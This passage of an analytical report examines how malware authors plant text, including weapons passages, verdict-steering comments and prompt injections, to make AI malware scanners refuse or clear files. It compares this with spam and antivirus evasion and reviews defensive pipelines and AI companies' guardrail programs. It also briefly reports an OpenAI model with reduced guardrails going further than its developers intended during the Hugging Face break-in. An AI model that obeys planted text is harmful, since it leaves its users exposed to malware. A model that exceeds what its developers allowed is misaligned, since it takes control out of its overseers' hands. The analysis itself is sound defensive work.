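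Microsoft's first fix, in April 2023, prevented remote deletion of databases but not every form of the attack. The company rated the remaining problems moderate and said it might fix them later. Kaspersky issued no patch but said it planned improvements. Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss*, which covers a follow-up talk in 2024, reports that the attacks still worked after the patches. TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases* says Microsoft partly accepted the findings but decided not to pursue them further.

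In Bar and Cohen's tests, an attacker needed only to get a server to store some text, which many public websites allow without a login. Techzine also says an attacker must first have access to the files or databases, which makes the attack sound harder than it was in those tests.

Wressnegger and colleagues suggest several repairs but don't measure their drawbacks. An antivirus company could exempt certain files from deletion, though malware might then hide in them. It could also limit each signature to one type of file, which would miss the same malware in another type. The researchers prefer signatures that check whether a pattern is really part of malicious code. This should reduce false alarms without leaving whole files unprotected, but it takes more work than matching bytes, and speed is the main advantage of simple signatures.

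Customers could also use the same company's scanner on their network and on their computers, so the network scanner stops the pattern before anyone stores it. Scanners from different companies wouldn't do this reliably, because only about 5% of the patterns fully overlapped with another company's. But a customer who relied on a single company would miss whatever malware that company missed.

Guardrails that react to weapons text in malware may have the same basic fault as these signatures if they classify the text by its content, regardless of its role in the file. The weapons text in the Hades packages was not a request from the analyst, just as a virus signature in a log is not a working virus.

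### Innocent words in spam

Spammers were adding innocent words to their messages by the early 2000s. They were trying to exploit filters that judged a message by its vocabulary. A naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, gives each word *w* a weight:

weight(*w*) = log [ P(*w* | spam) / P(*w* | legitimate) ]

P(*w* | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word, and P(*w* | legitimate) is the same probability for legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights, adjusts the total for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the result is too high. A word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail therefore cancels out one that is ten times as common in spam.

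Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many innocent words a spammer would need to get a message past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 messages from early May 2004. Both filters give words weights, but the maximum entropy filter sets them to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible.

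They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to users who had mislabelled messages. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

| What the attacker could learn from | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
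|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections of text | None | 112 | 149 |
| The filter's answers, with a quick search | About 3,100 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| The filter's answers, with a thorough search | About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

An attacker who could see how the filter classified messages needed far fewer words, but first had to send thousands of test messages. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary spam but much easier to defeat with this feedback, so a company that compared the two filters only on ordinary mail would have chosen the more vulnerable one.

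Lowd and Meek found that adding words picked at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers already used such words so often. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites their study as showing that random or common words don't work when the attacker has no feedback. That is broadly right for those words, but Lowd and Meek got much better results without feedback by choosing words more carefully.

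The only effective defence they found was to retrain the filters often, using examples of the attack. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam under the attacks that used feedback, and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. After retraining, both filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as they had before the attack, sometimes slightly more, and did at least as well as before on ordinary spam.

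These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Lowd and Meek used the test results to decide how much weight to give the new examples, and they apparently tested the retrained filters on the same word lists as before. The experiment shows that a filter can learn to resist a known list, but not how it would handle a new one. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words.

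Other defences had clearer drawbacks. Limiting the weight of any one word made attackers need 60% to 100% more words to defeat the maximum entropy filter, but stricter limits would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail. Giving inconsistent answers would have made the filter harder to study, but it would have had to misclassify some messages on purpose, and a patient attacker could have averaged out the errors.

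Retraining can also cause false alarms. If spammers fill their messages with ordinary words, a filter that learns from those messages may start to treat the words as signs of spam. Virus Bulletin describes an experiment in which a filter classified messages as spam too readily and blocked more legitimate mail. The researchers proposed ignoring common words, or treating a word as neutral if an attacker could easily guess that the recipient uses it. Either change would reduce the damage, but the filter would also lose any information those words provide about a message.

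### False alarms in language-model safeguards

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found that attackers could trigger false alarms in language models' safeguards and so deny legitimate users an answer. The two existing defences they tested made the attack less successful, but the safeguards then detected less than 30% of unsafe content and wrongly flagged more than 10% of ordinary requests. Such a repair would do more damage than the retraining that Lowd and Meek tested on spam filters, because the safeguard would no longer serve its main purpose.

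## What defenders and AI companies do about refusals

A company that screens files with another company's language model usually can't fix the model's guardrail, but it can decide what its own software does after a refusal. Most published advice to defenders is about that decision. The AI companies decide how strict the guardrail is and which customers get a looser one.

### Holding files that have no verdict

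Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a null result and sending the file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. Zscaler likewise says that a scanner should escalate a file the model refuses to analyze and never mark it as safe. The extra work this creates depends mainly on how often the model refuses harmless files.

Suppose a company scans 10,000 files, of which 10 are malicious, and two of those 10 contain a refusal trigger that always works. The model also refuses about 50 (0.5%) of the harmless files, which contain no trigger. If the pipeline fails open, the two malicious files get through this stage. If it fails closed, about 52 files go to review, and about 4% of those are malicious, compared with 0.1% of all the files.

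If *r* is the share of harmless files that the model refuses, the malicious share of the review queue is:

2 / (2 + 9,990 × *r*)

The table compares two values of *r* and assumes that each review takes 15 minutes.

| | 0.5% of harmless files refused | 5% of harmless files refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless files held | about 50 | about 500 |
| Malicious files held | 2 | 2 |
| Malicious share of the queue | about 4% | about 0.4% |
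| Time to review the queue | 13 hours | about 125 hours |

At the higher rate, reviewers would do almost ten times the work to find the same two files. The queue would take three people a full working week. They might start clearing refused files after a glance, which would bring back some of the risk of failing open.

Attackers could also lengthen the queue on purpose. ESET warns that they might steer AI agents towards actions that need human review and exploit the delay. Frichette suggests an alert for sudden rises in refusals, which should catch a flood of files that trigger them. It wouldn't catch the two files in the example, because a total of about 50 refusals would normally vary by about seven in either direction.

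### Marking the file's contents as data

Cohen also advises putting the file in a clearly marked block and telling the model to examine everything inside rather than treat it as a request. Zscaler adds that text from a package should never be able to enter the scanner's own instructions. This is hard to guarantee because the model still reads the instructions and the file as one sequence. AI companies therefore also train models to resist planted instructions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection.

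Marking part of the input as a file for analysis is unlikely to stop a guardrail from triggering. Cohen points out that the guardrail evaluates the whole input at once, including any passage about weapons inside the marked block. A guardrail that skipped marked blocks would be easy to abuse, because someone who wanted weapons advice could present the request as a file for analysis.

A pipeline could instead remove comments before the model reads the code. This would have removed the weapons text from the Hades packages and the GuardBreaker script without changing what either program does, but it wouldn't have removed Gaslight's messages, which are part of a compiled program. The company would also need to keep the original file, since the planted text is evidence.

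### Checks that don't use a model

Static rules and sandboxes still work when a model refuses. Cohen lists three signs that showed the Shai-Hulud package was malicious without using AI. The package ran a script on installation, although it supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe other code and don't need to run anything. It also decoded and ran a long scrambled string, and it depended on Bun for no apparent reason.

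Running rules like these on every file takes little compute, but each rule describes a particular habit that attackers can change. Some legitimate packages also run scripts on installation. In the example, the rules would be most useful for deciding which of the 52 files a person should read first.

A company could run every refused file in a sandbox even if it couldn't run every file it receives. At two minutes per file, one virtual machine would finish 52 files in under two hours. It would need almost 17 hours for the 502 files in the second case, but ten machines could finish them in less than two. The sandbox would still miss malware that does nothing malicious while running there.

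Zscaler also recommends a release cooldown, which stops users from installing a package until it has been public for some time. A one-day cooldown would have blocked the six scientific packages in the Hades campaign, because PyPI quarantined all of them within 30 minutes. A cooldown works only if somebody else examines the package in the meantime, and it delays urgent security fixes.

### Asking a second model

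ESET argues that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and recommends using several models alongside other tools and human experts. The second model has to be different from the first, because Anthropic warns programmers that sending a refused request back to the same model usually gets another refusal. For files with planted text, a model from another company or one that the defender runs locally seems the better choice, since several such models read the file that Claude's guardrail blocked in Cohen's test.

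Suppose a second model in the example gives verdicts on 45 of the 50 harmless files and one of the two malicious ones. The reviewers have six files to read instead of 52, but the company relies on the second model's verdicts for the other 46. If the model clears the malicious file it analyzed, the company loses half the benefit of failing closed. A safer rule would release a refused file only if the second model, the static rules and the sandbox all found nothing wrong, and it would still save most of the reviewers' time.

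### Treating planted text as evidence

Cohen's last recommendation is to treat text written to manipulate an analyzer as a sign that something is wrong with the file, whatever the analyzer decides. This is reasonable, because developers of ordinary programs have little need to discourage anyone from examining them.

However, harmless files can contain the same text. Fetterman's article quotes the FRUITSHELL comment, so a scanner that blocked every copy of the comment would also block a security company's warning about it. Talos has also published the search filters it uses to find such text. Guzmán Lorenzo's test programs contained material about weapons but no malware. Frichette's page still shows the refusal string that Anthropic has disabled, and developers may have old copies of it in their test data.

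Configuration files for AI coding tools are harder to screen because they exist to give instructions to an AI. In June 2026 attackers planted a rule file for the coding tool Cursor that contained a prompt injection. Ordinary rule files also address a model, so a scanner has to assess what the instructions would make the model do. Zscaler advises companies to review these files as carefully as source code.

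Suppose that ten of the 9,990 harmless files in the example and the two malicious files with triggers contain text that looks meant to manipulate an AI. A rule that searched for such text would flag 12 files, of which two (about 17%) would be malicious. A flag from this rule is a much better reason to review a file than a refusal alone, but a company that automatically blocked all 12 would block ten harmless files.

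### Refusal signals that software can detect

A pipeline can hold a refused file only if its software recognises the refusal. Responses from Anthropic's current models mark a blocked request in the field that gives the reason the answer ended, and usually include the policy area that triggered the filter. This includes Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that a company might choose for scanning many files. The accompanying explanation is meant for people to read, and Anthropic tells programmers not to write software that depends on its wording, which can change.

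The policy area given for a refusal could help with triage. Suspected malware may set off a cybersecurity filter by itself, but a biology refusal for a package that formats dates would strongly suggest that somebody had planted text in it. The evidence would be weaker for the six Hades packages, since they were genuine tools for biologists. Some refusals also come with no policy area.

Anthropic's guides differ on whether refusals that the model writes itself carry the same signal as a blocked request. The billing guide for Fable 5 says they do, while the streaming guide treats them as ordinary text. A careful programmer would therefore not rely on the signal alone. The pipeline could require a verdict in a fixed format and hold any file that doesn't get one. This would also cover crashes and answers that were cut short.

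Clear signals help attackers too, because anyone with an account can test a file and see whether it triggers the filter. Anthropic initially kept some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible to users. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust and take longer to build. It nevertheless called the invisible ones "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to give a reason for each refusal. Visible safeguards are better for a malware scanner, because a hidden intervention could leave an incomplete analysis that the pipeline would accept as finished.

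### Verified access for security professionals

By August 2026, many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both loosen their filters for security professionals they have vetted.

Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October. The lowest, Defense Access, covers malware analysis and incident response and is open to individuals as well as organisations. The other two are for testing systems by attacking them with permission. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must show that it is a registered business and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide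 within two days, so a team that applies only after an attack begins could lose much of the most critical time for responding.

By default, the program covers only an organisation's own security work, so a company that scans files for malware on behalf of customers needs separate approval. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data, which may be a problem if that data includes customers' information. Members can still get refusals for permitted work.

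The program didn't cover Fable before the October change and still doesn't, so the company's looser filters probably didn't apply to it. This may explain why Fable's safeguards blocked most of Talos's early attempts to analyse logs from a verified account.

The program changes only the cybersecurity filters, which is its most important limit in dealing with planted text. Anthropic keeps its safeguards for other subjects, such as biology, in every tier. A verified analyst should therefore get fewer refusals caused by the malware itself, but might get just as many caused by a planted passage about biological weapons.

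OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar program from May. Its filters block fewer requests from verified defenders, including requests to analyse malware or reverse engineer compiled programs. OpenAI still blocks requests to deploy malware or steal passwords, and it requires accounts to have strong protection against phishing. That protection matters because a criminal who took over a verified account would also get the looser filters.

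In August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, another program for defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters for cybersecurity requests can block legitimate defence. One tier, Daybreak Blue, removes those filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses some requests because of its training. The other tier, Daybreak Red, gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

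In OpenAI's own test, changing the training raised the share of advanced requests completed far more than removing the filters did. The requests included getting past a login and combining several software flaws into an attack. According to SecurityBrief UK, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal filters and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes those filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained differently, completed 95.0%.

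Those requests were much closer to attacking than to reading a suspicious file, so the test doesn't show what Daybreak Blue does for malware analysis. In Cohen's test, a filter kept the analyst from getting a correct answer, so removing it should help more. A company deciding whether to apply would need to find out which kind of refusal its scanner is getting.

The newest models may be the hardest to use for malware analysis. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra reviews and repairs code but won't produce working demonstrations of an attack. OpenAI planned to relax some restrictions for trusted users through Daybreak, and malware analysis was among the tasks it intended to support.

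### More precise guardrails

AI companies can also reduce mistaken refusals for everyone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of times Fable 5 handed a biology request to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The improvement was mainly in everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic still sends requests about life sciences research and development to its Opus models, so software for geneticists may have benefited less.

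Fable 5.1 followed in September with more precise cybersecurity filters. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. The filters still redirect some work that could help either attackers or defenders, including searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

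If a change like this cut refusals of harmless files by 60%, from 5% to 2%, the review queue in the invented example would shrink from about 502 files to 202 and still include both files with triggers. But Anthropic's figure comes from programming sessions and may not apply to a service that mostly reads suspicious files.

More precise filters may not help much against refusal triggers. Companies usually reduce mistaken refusals by allowing more borderline requests, but attackers deliberately plant passages about weapons that are extreme enough to be clearly disallowed. A filter would have to recognise that the passage is part of the file and that the analyst isn't asking for what it describes.

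### Passing requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it had Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, answer requests that Fable's filters blocked. Anthropic argued that this was a far better experience than an outright refusal and promised to tell users whenever it happened. The argument is strong for malware triage, because a less capable model's analysis is usually more useful than none.

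However, the customer doesn't get Fable's abilities on those requests. The system card, Anthropic's report on testing the model, found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its filters kept passing them to Opus. A company that paid for Fable to examine its most difficult malware might get Opus for many of those files. The response includes the name of the model that answered, so the company can record it and decide whether the file needs further analysis.

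Developers who use Anthropic's API have to turn the fallback on. They can let Anthropic choose the replacement model or name up to three models from a permitted list. Some categories of refusal have no recommended replacement, so those refusals stand. A replacement can also refuse. If it has reached its usage limit, the customer gets the original refusal, so a flood of blocked files could use up that limit when the customer most needs the fallback.

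Several details matter for scanners in particular:

- Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't work for batches, which companies use to process many requests together. The customer has to collect the refused files and submit them again.
- After a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. One refused file could therefore change which model reads the files after it, unless each file has its own conversation.
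- If an AI agent passes part of its work to other agents, the setting doesn't carry over to them. One of them could lose its part of the analysis to a refusal while the main agent carried on.

Anthropic advises customers to count refusals and successful fallbacks separately and to set an alert for the gap between them. In a scanner, that gap is the number of files that no model analyzed.

Fallback also costs money. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output, including those under its biology category. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused file of 100,000 tokens would cost $1, and the company that submitted it would then pay for a second model to read it. Anthropic charges for these refusals only in categories where it measures few mistaken ones. Cybersecurity isn't one of those categories, which suggests that its cybersecurity filter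 is wrong more often.

### What fewer refusals would cost

A post by Anthropic explains what Fable 5's cybersecurity filter should and shouldn't block. It lists reverse engineering malware as harmless work, and writing, improving or debugging malware as prohibited. The two can be hard for a filter to tell apart, because both involve harmful code and a good analysis describes how that code works.

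A filter has to draw a line somewhere between harmless and harmful requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. At a strict setting, it blocks 5,000 of the harmless requests and 99 of the harmful ones. At a looser setting, it blocks 500 and 95. Loosening the filter therefore lets through 4,500 more harmless requests and four more harmful ones. That might be a good tradeoff if the four requests would produce crude malware that is already easy to find, but a terrible one if they would help someone make a biological weapon.

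Anthropic's wide safety margin is also meant to limit the harm from jailbreaks. The company says that many jailbreaks get only one narrow kind of request past the filter. If the filter also blocks much harmless work close to the dangerous requests, such a jailbreak may unlock only harmless work. According to Anthropic, the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind. A narrower margin would make the model more useful to defenders, but it might let the next jailbreak reach something more harmful.

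Verified access avoids part of this trade-off by giving people the company trusts a different setting. Another way is to limit what a product can return. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can direct a model themselves, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a specific result, such as a security alert. Anthropic now accepts applications for defensive products of this kind if customers can't see the model's raw output.

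A malware scanner fits that description well. If it returns only a label and a short list of suspicious functions, it can pass on little weapons advice, whatever the file contains. The same reasoning would support a looser biology filter for scanners, but Anthropic's verification program doesn't offer one.

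## What the earlier contests predict

AI companies are still adjusting their guardrails and access programs, so nobody can yet say how the contest over refusal triggers will turn out. The older contests offer some guidance, because those attackers also found easy ways to make automated analysis fail. The table compares the older cases with those from 2025 and 2026. The attacker's effort is the work of adding the trick to one more file or message after somebody has worked out how to do it.

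| Case | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Visibility of the trick | Evidence that it worked | Who could repair it | What attackers did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | Very low | Unpacking or a sandbox run | High, but harmless programs use it too | Strong | Antivirus companies | Added code that obstructs unpacking |
| Checks for a virtual machine | Low, plus the loss of some victims | Extra runs or physical computers | Low until analysts compare several runs | Strong | Sandbox makers, in part | Used them less by 2020; some malware later checked for a real user |
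| Game text against Cylance | Very low, after about a week of research | New checks and fewer features | High | Strong, in tests | Cylance | No reports |
| Innocent words in spam | Low, but the shortest lists took thousands of test messages | Frequent retraining | High | Strong, in tests | The filter's operator | No measurements |
| Verdict steering (Skynet, FRUITSHELL) | Very low | Comparing the text with the code | High | Mixed, in tests | AI companies and scanner makers | At least four actors copied FRUITSHELL's comment |
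| Claude test string | Very low | Filtering the string and detecting refusals | High | Good for web pages and one AI agent; none for malware | Anthropic; customers could filter it | No reports since the patch |
| Weapons text (Hades, GuardBreaker) | Very low | Reviewing refused files | High | Mixed, in tests | AI companies; customers control only what follows a refusal | Similar text appeared in a second campaign; no proven link |
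| Gaslight's false messages | Low | Checking the claims against the real system | Moderate | None published | Scanner makers | No reports |

All of these tricks take little effort to repeat, but the evidence that they worked varies widely. Researchers have measured packing and sandbox evasion in many thousands of malware samples. No public report shows that planted text got malware past a scanner and onto a victim's computer.

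The record of earlier contests probably makes evasion look more successful than it usually was. Researchers tend to study a trick when many attackers use it or when it beats a well-known product, and a trick that failed immediately would have left little to study. Security companies, by contrast, reported refusal triggers soon after finding them, before anyone knew whether the method would last.

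### How much AI-linked malware reaches real computers

Most malware connected with AI may never reach a victim. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that only 12 of 405 samples (3%) were found on customers' computers running Palo Alto Networks' security software. The rest were mainly demonstrations of a technique, files that security teams used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product.

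Unit 42's count of AI-linked malware is very broad. It includes ransomware that used a language model, but also hidden cryptocurrency miners that simply had "ChatGPT" in their filenames. Seven of the 12 samples were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, whose author probably wrote part of it with a model's help. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as containing text aimed at an AI scanner.

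The dates also limit what the count can show about refusal triggers. Unit 42 published the count in August 2026, but the records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025. They end about a year before researchers found the Hades packages.

Even for other AI-linked malware, 3% is a poor measure of danger. Unit 42 searched for exact copies of each file, so it would have missed slightly altered versions. The percentage also doesn't reflect how widely each file spread. One of the 12, a fake recipe application, appeared in more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, but it counts the same as an experiment that nobody released.

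Two other companies also found fewer serious attacks than the number of AI-linked samples might suggest. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* (2026) reviewed 86 AI-tagged cases from July 2025 to June 2026 and confirmed that attackers used AI in 34 of them. The security company Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the AI-assisted malware in its collection to targeted attacks, known attackers or criminals seeking money. These figures don't measure refusal triggers either.

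### Attackers copy cheap tricks that may not work

Planted text can help a malware author at some targets and hurt at others. Let *g* be the share of targets where the text gets the file past a scanner that would otherwise have caught it, and *l* the share where the text gives away a file that would otherwise have passed. If the malware reaches *N* targets, each worth *V* to the author, and adding the text costs *c*, the author comes out ahead when:

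*N* × (*g* − *l*) × *V* > *c*

Copying two lines takes almost no effort, so even a small advantage makes it worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that malware reaches 1,000 targets, that 1% of them rely entirely on an AI scanner, and that the text defeats this scanner 35% of the time. The malware's author gains 3.5 targets on average, so adding the text is still worthwhile if it leads one other target to detect the file.

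Malware authors usually can't observe *g* or *l*, so they may keep using a trick that hurts them, as spammers apparently did with random dictionary words.

The copying of FRUITSHELL's comment fits this prediction, since nobody has shown that the comment works reliably. But nine copies in 15 months is slow for something so easy to copy. Packing, which did work, spread much further, so attackers may respond to results more than the prediction assumes. The weapons text in Hades and GuardBreaker is weaker evidence of copying, because their developers could have chosen the subject independently.

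Researchers could test the prediction by tracking particular passages over time. The prediction would be wrong if malware authors stopped using a passage soon after tests showed that it had no effect on models, while passages that worked kept spreading. Researchers would have to search for reworded versions too, since an author who changed a few words might otherwise seem to have stopped using the passage.

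### Visible tricks become warning signs

Planted text can affect a model only if the model receives it, so a defender can search the same input for it. Each scanner that treats such text as suspicious increases *l*. In the example above, the author would be worse off once the text exposed the file at four targets.

Packing is meant to hide malware from analysis, but it can itself make a file suspicious, though it doesn't prove the file is malicious. The fake recipe application had a valid digital signature, which at first kept static checks from flagging it. According to Unit 42, the security software then detected that the signer was uncommon in the organisation and that the file's contents looked almost perfectly random, a sign of packing or encryption. The final verdict came from a sandbox.

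Talos's CAIRN toolkit handles planted text similarly, sorting its evidence into three levels. According to Fetterman, the lowest level shows only that a file contains something related to AI, such as the address of a model provider. The middle level, which includes text meant to evade AI analysis, covers combinations of evidence that suggest an attacker is using or targeting AI. A file reaches the highest level only if it matches a known malware family.

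CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* proposes using guardrails' reactions to help find software flaws. Refusals could similarly help with malware triage, but a refusal would be a much weaker clue if the scanner also refused many harmless files.

It is less certain that planted text has led to many detections. No conventional engine that scans files without running them had flagged Gaslight by 23 June, but Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* shows 29 security vendors detecting a sample later. Those vendors may just have added the file's hash after SentinelLABS published its findings. For the Hades packages, SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* (2026) lists the signs Socket told defenders to look for: Python startup files that run code, recent downloads of Bun, unfamiliar payload files and new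 compiled components. Defenders can check for all of these without reading the comment about weapons.

The prediction would be wrong if rules that detect planted text caught almost no malware that other rules missed, or if they flagged so many harmless files that defenders turned them off. A company could test this by running such a rule on all its files for a month without blocking any, then counting the malware that only this rule found and the harmless files it flagged.

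### Several kinds of analysis last longer than one

Different kinds of analysis fail for different reasons. If an AI scanner, a sandbox and a set of static rules each missed 20% of malware independently, all three would miss only 0.8% of it (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Real failures overlap more, partly because attackers combine tricks. UAC-0099, for example, put a weapons request in a script that installs malware, and the malware itself checks for sandboxes.

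Cisco Talos similarly says that defenders have an advantage because attackers have to avoid detection at every step, while defenders have to detect the attack only once.

The older contests mostly support this prediction. Sandboxes could examine packed files that signatures missed, and running a file in several environments exposed malware that had stayed quiet in one sandbox. Skylight's added text defeated Cylance so often because the product depended heavily on one model.

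Recent evidence is consistent with the earlier contests. When Arctic Wolf collected the AI-assisted malware samples it analysed, signature-based antivirus missed 39% of them, but the company says that defenders who monitor several layers can still detect the malware's behaviour. All 12 samples that Unit 42 found on customers' computers set off alerts, and none required a new kind of detection. The Hades packages were detectable from their uploads and code, regardless of how an AI scanner responded to the comment.

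Arctic Wolf and Palo Alto Networks both sell layered security products, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Unit 42's result isn't entirely circular, because Unit 42 searched computers for the files separately from the alerts and could have found a file that had set off no alert. But the search didn't cover computers without the company's software, and it didn't test planted text.

Adding more tools helps only if they still run when the AI model refuses. ESET advises companies to find out what an AI tool inspects, where it sits in the chain of decisions and what happens when it can't finish a task.

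A good test would compare a layered service with one that relies on a single model, using the same malware with and without planted text, and repeat this as the models change. The prediction would be wrong if the single model caught as much malware as the layered service. A smaller difference could still matter to customers, because every extra layer costs money and can cause false alarms.

### Costs shift to files without a clear verdict

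When a cheap check becomes less reliable, defenders can accept more missed malware or pay to examine some files more closely. If a model request costs *m*, a review costs *r*, and a share *u* of files needs review, the average cost per file is:

*m* + *u* × *r*

Human review can become the largest expense even when the model handles nearly every file. If a model request costs 2 cents and a person's review costs $15, reviewing 0.5% of files adds 7.5 cents to the average cost of a file, almost four times the price of the model request. Reviewing 5% adds 75 cents.

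Sandbox developers faced a similar problem, so *BareCloud* ran its full comparison on only a selection of files. Those extra runs used machines, but a file that an AI model refuses to analyze may need a skilled person.

There is little direct evidence of this shift for refusal triggers. Cisco Talos doesn't report how many files were refused or how many hours people spend on them, but it advises companies to record how often each model gives a usable answer, along with its cost and speed. Those records would allow a direct test, especially if companies also noted which files contained planted text.

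A second model may end up doing most of the extra work instead of people. Suppose it also cost 2 cents a request and gave reliable verdicts on 90% of the files the first model refused. If the first model refused 5% of all files, the second model and the remaining human reviews would together add about 7.6 cents per file, compared with 75 cents if people reviewed every refused file. Hugging Face also switched models when guardrails blocked its investigation, although it did so for the whole job.

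The prediction would be wrong if planted refusal triggers became more common while spending on refused files stayed flat or fell. This could happen if AI companies trained their guardrails to recognise text that belongs to a file under analysis. Even if spending rose, a company would still need to separate the effect of planted triggers from that of ordinary refusals, which already interrupt genuine security work.

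### What attackers have changed so far

These predictions depend partly on how attackers respond when a trick fails, and there is little evidence on this for planted text. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the Claude test string by May 2026, and researchers reported the weapons text in June. This timing is consistent with attackers switching because the string stopped working, but the weapons text may be older than the first reports of it, and its author may never have used the string.

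The only suggested connection between the two is weak. OX Security suspected that the GitHub user with the test string belonged to TeamPCP, and Raj attributes Hades to the same group. Stronger evidence would be a series of files by one author that contain the string before the patch and weapons text after it.

The Hades attackers changed their delivery method within days. The first wave used files that ran when Python started. In the second wave, Socket found that the payload ran in a different way, according to SecurityWeek. This change doesn't show that the attackers were responding to AI scanners.

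Fetterman reports a broader progression over 18 months, from simple anti-analysis techniques to more advanced ones. Malware authors may have learned from earlier attempts, or more skilled authors may have taken up the idea, since the samples come from several malware families. To find out which, researchers would need to follow one author's files and learn what happened to the earlier ones.

Reports about the later use of other malware don't fill this gap. SentinelOne's *Don’t Call Us, We’ll Call Your APIs* (2026) describes the North Korean group TraderTraitor, which attacked a company called LayerZero in April. After that attack was disclosed, SentinelOne found the same Mac backdoors at another victim. This doesn't show whether the second infection began before or after the disclosure, and it isn't evidence that anyone reused Gaslight's false messages.

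### Where the comparison breaks down

Text planted to trigger a refusal must be readable in the model's input, while malware can hide a sandbox check inside compiled or encrypted code. Analysts may discover such a check only when the program behaves differently on two computers. Refusal triggers may therefore be easier to detect than the history of sandbox evasion suggests.

Repairs can also reach customers faster, because an AI company can change a guardrail on its own servers and protect every customer at once. Cylance also fixed its own servers quickly, but Skylight found the home edition still exposed about two months later. But an AI company can make a guardrail stricter just as quickly, and a scanner that worked in last month's test might then start refusing files even though the customer changed nothing.

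The operator of a spam filter could retrain it on new examples, but a company that rents access to a model can't repair the guardrail itself. It can only change its own software, switch models or ask for different access. Cisco Talos wants security teams to be able to remove particular safeguards temporarily, with authorisation. It says the leading AI companies don't offer this, although OpenAI's Daybreak Blue comes close for cybersecurity filters.

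Cohen points out that making a guardrail more cautious can also make the attack more reliable. By contrast, disguising a sandbox better usually made evasion harder. Attacks that used antivirus signatures to get legitimate files deleted are a closer precedent, because they also exploited the detector's sensitivity.

Loosening a model's guardrails can harm people who have nothing to do with the scanner, because the same model may also answer someone who wants help with an attack or a weapon. An antivirus company that loosened its detector mainly put its own customers at risk. The security company ThreatDown sees the dangers of both loose and strict guardrails in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. With reduced guardrails, OpenAI's model went further than its developers intended, and within days other models' guardrails blocked the people investigating the break-in. The older contests can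 help a company estimate how much malware a looser filter would catch, but they are little help in weighing that benefit against harm to the public.
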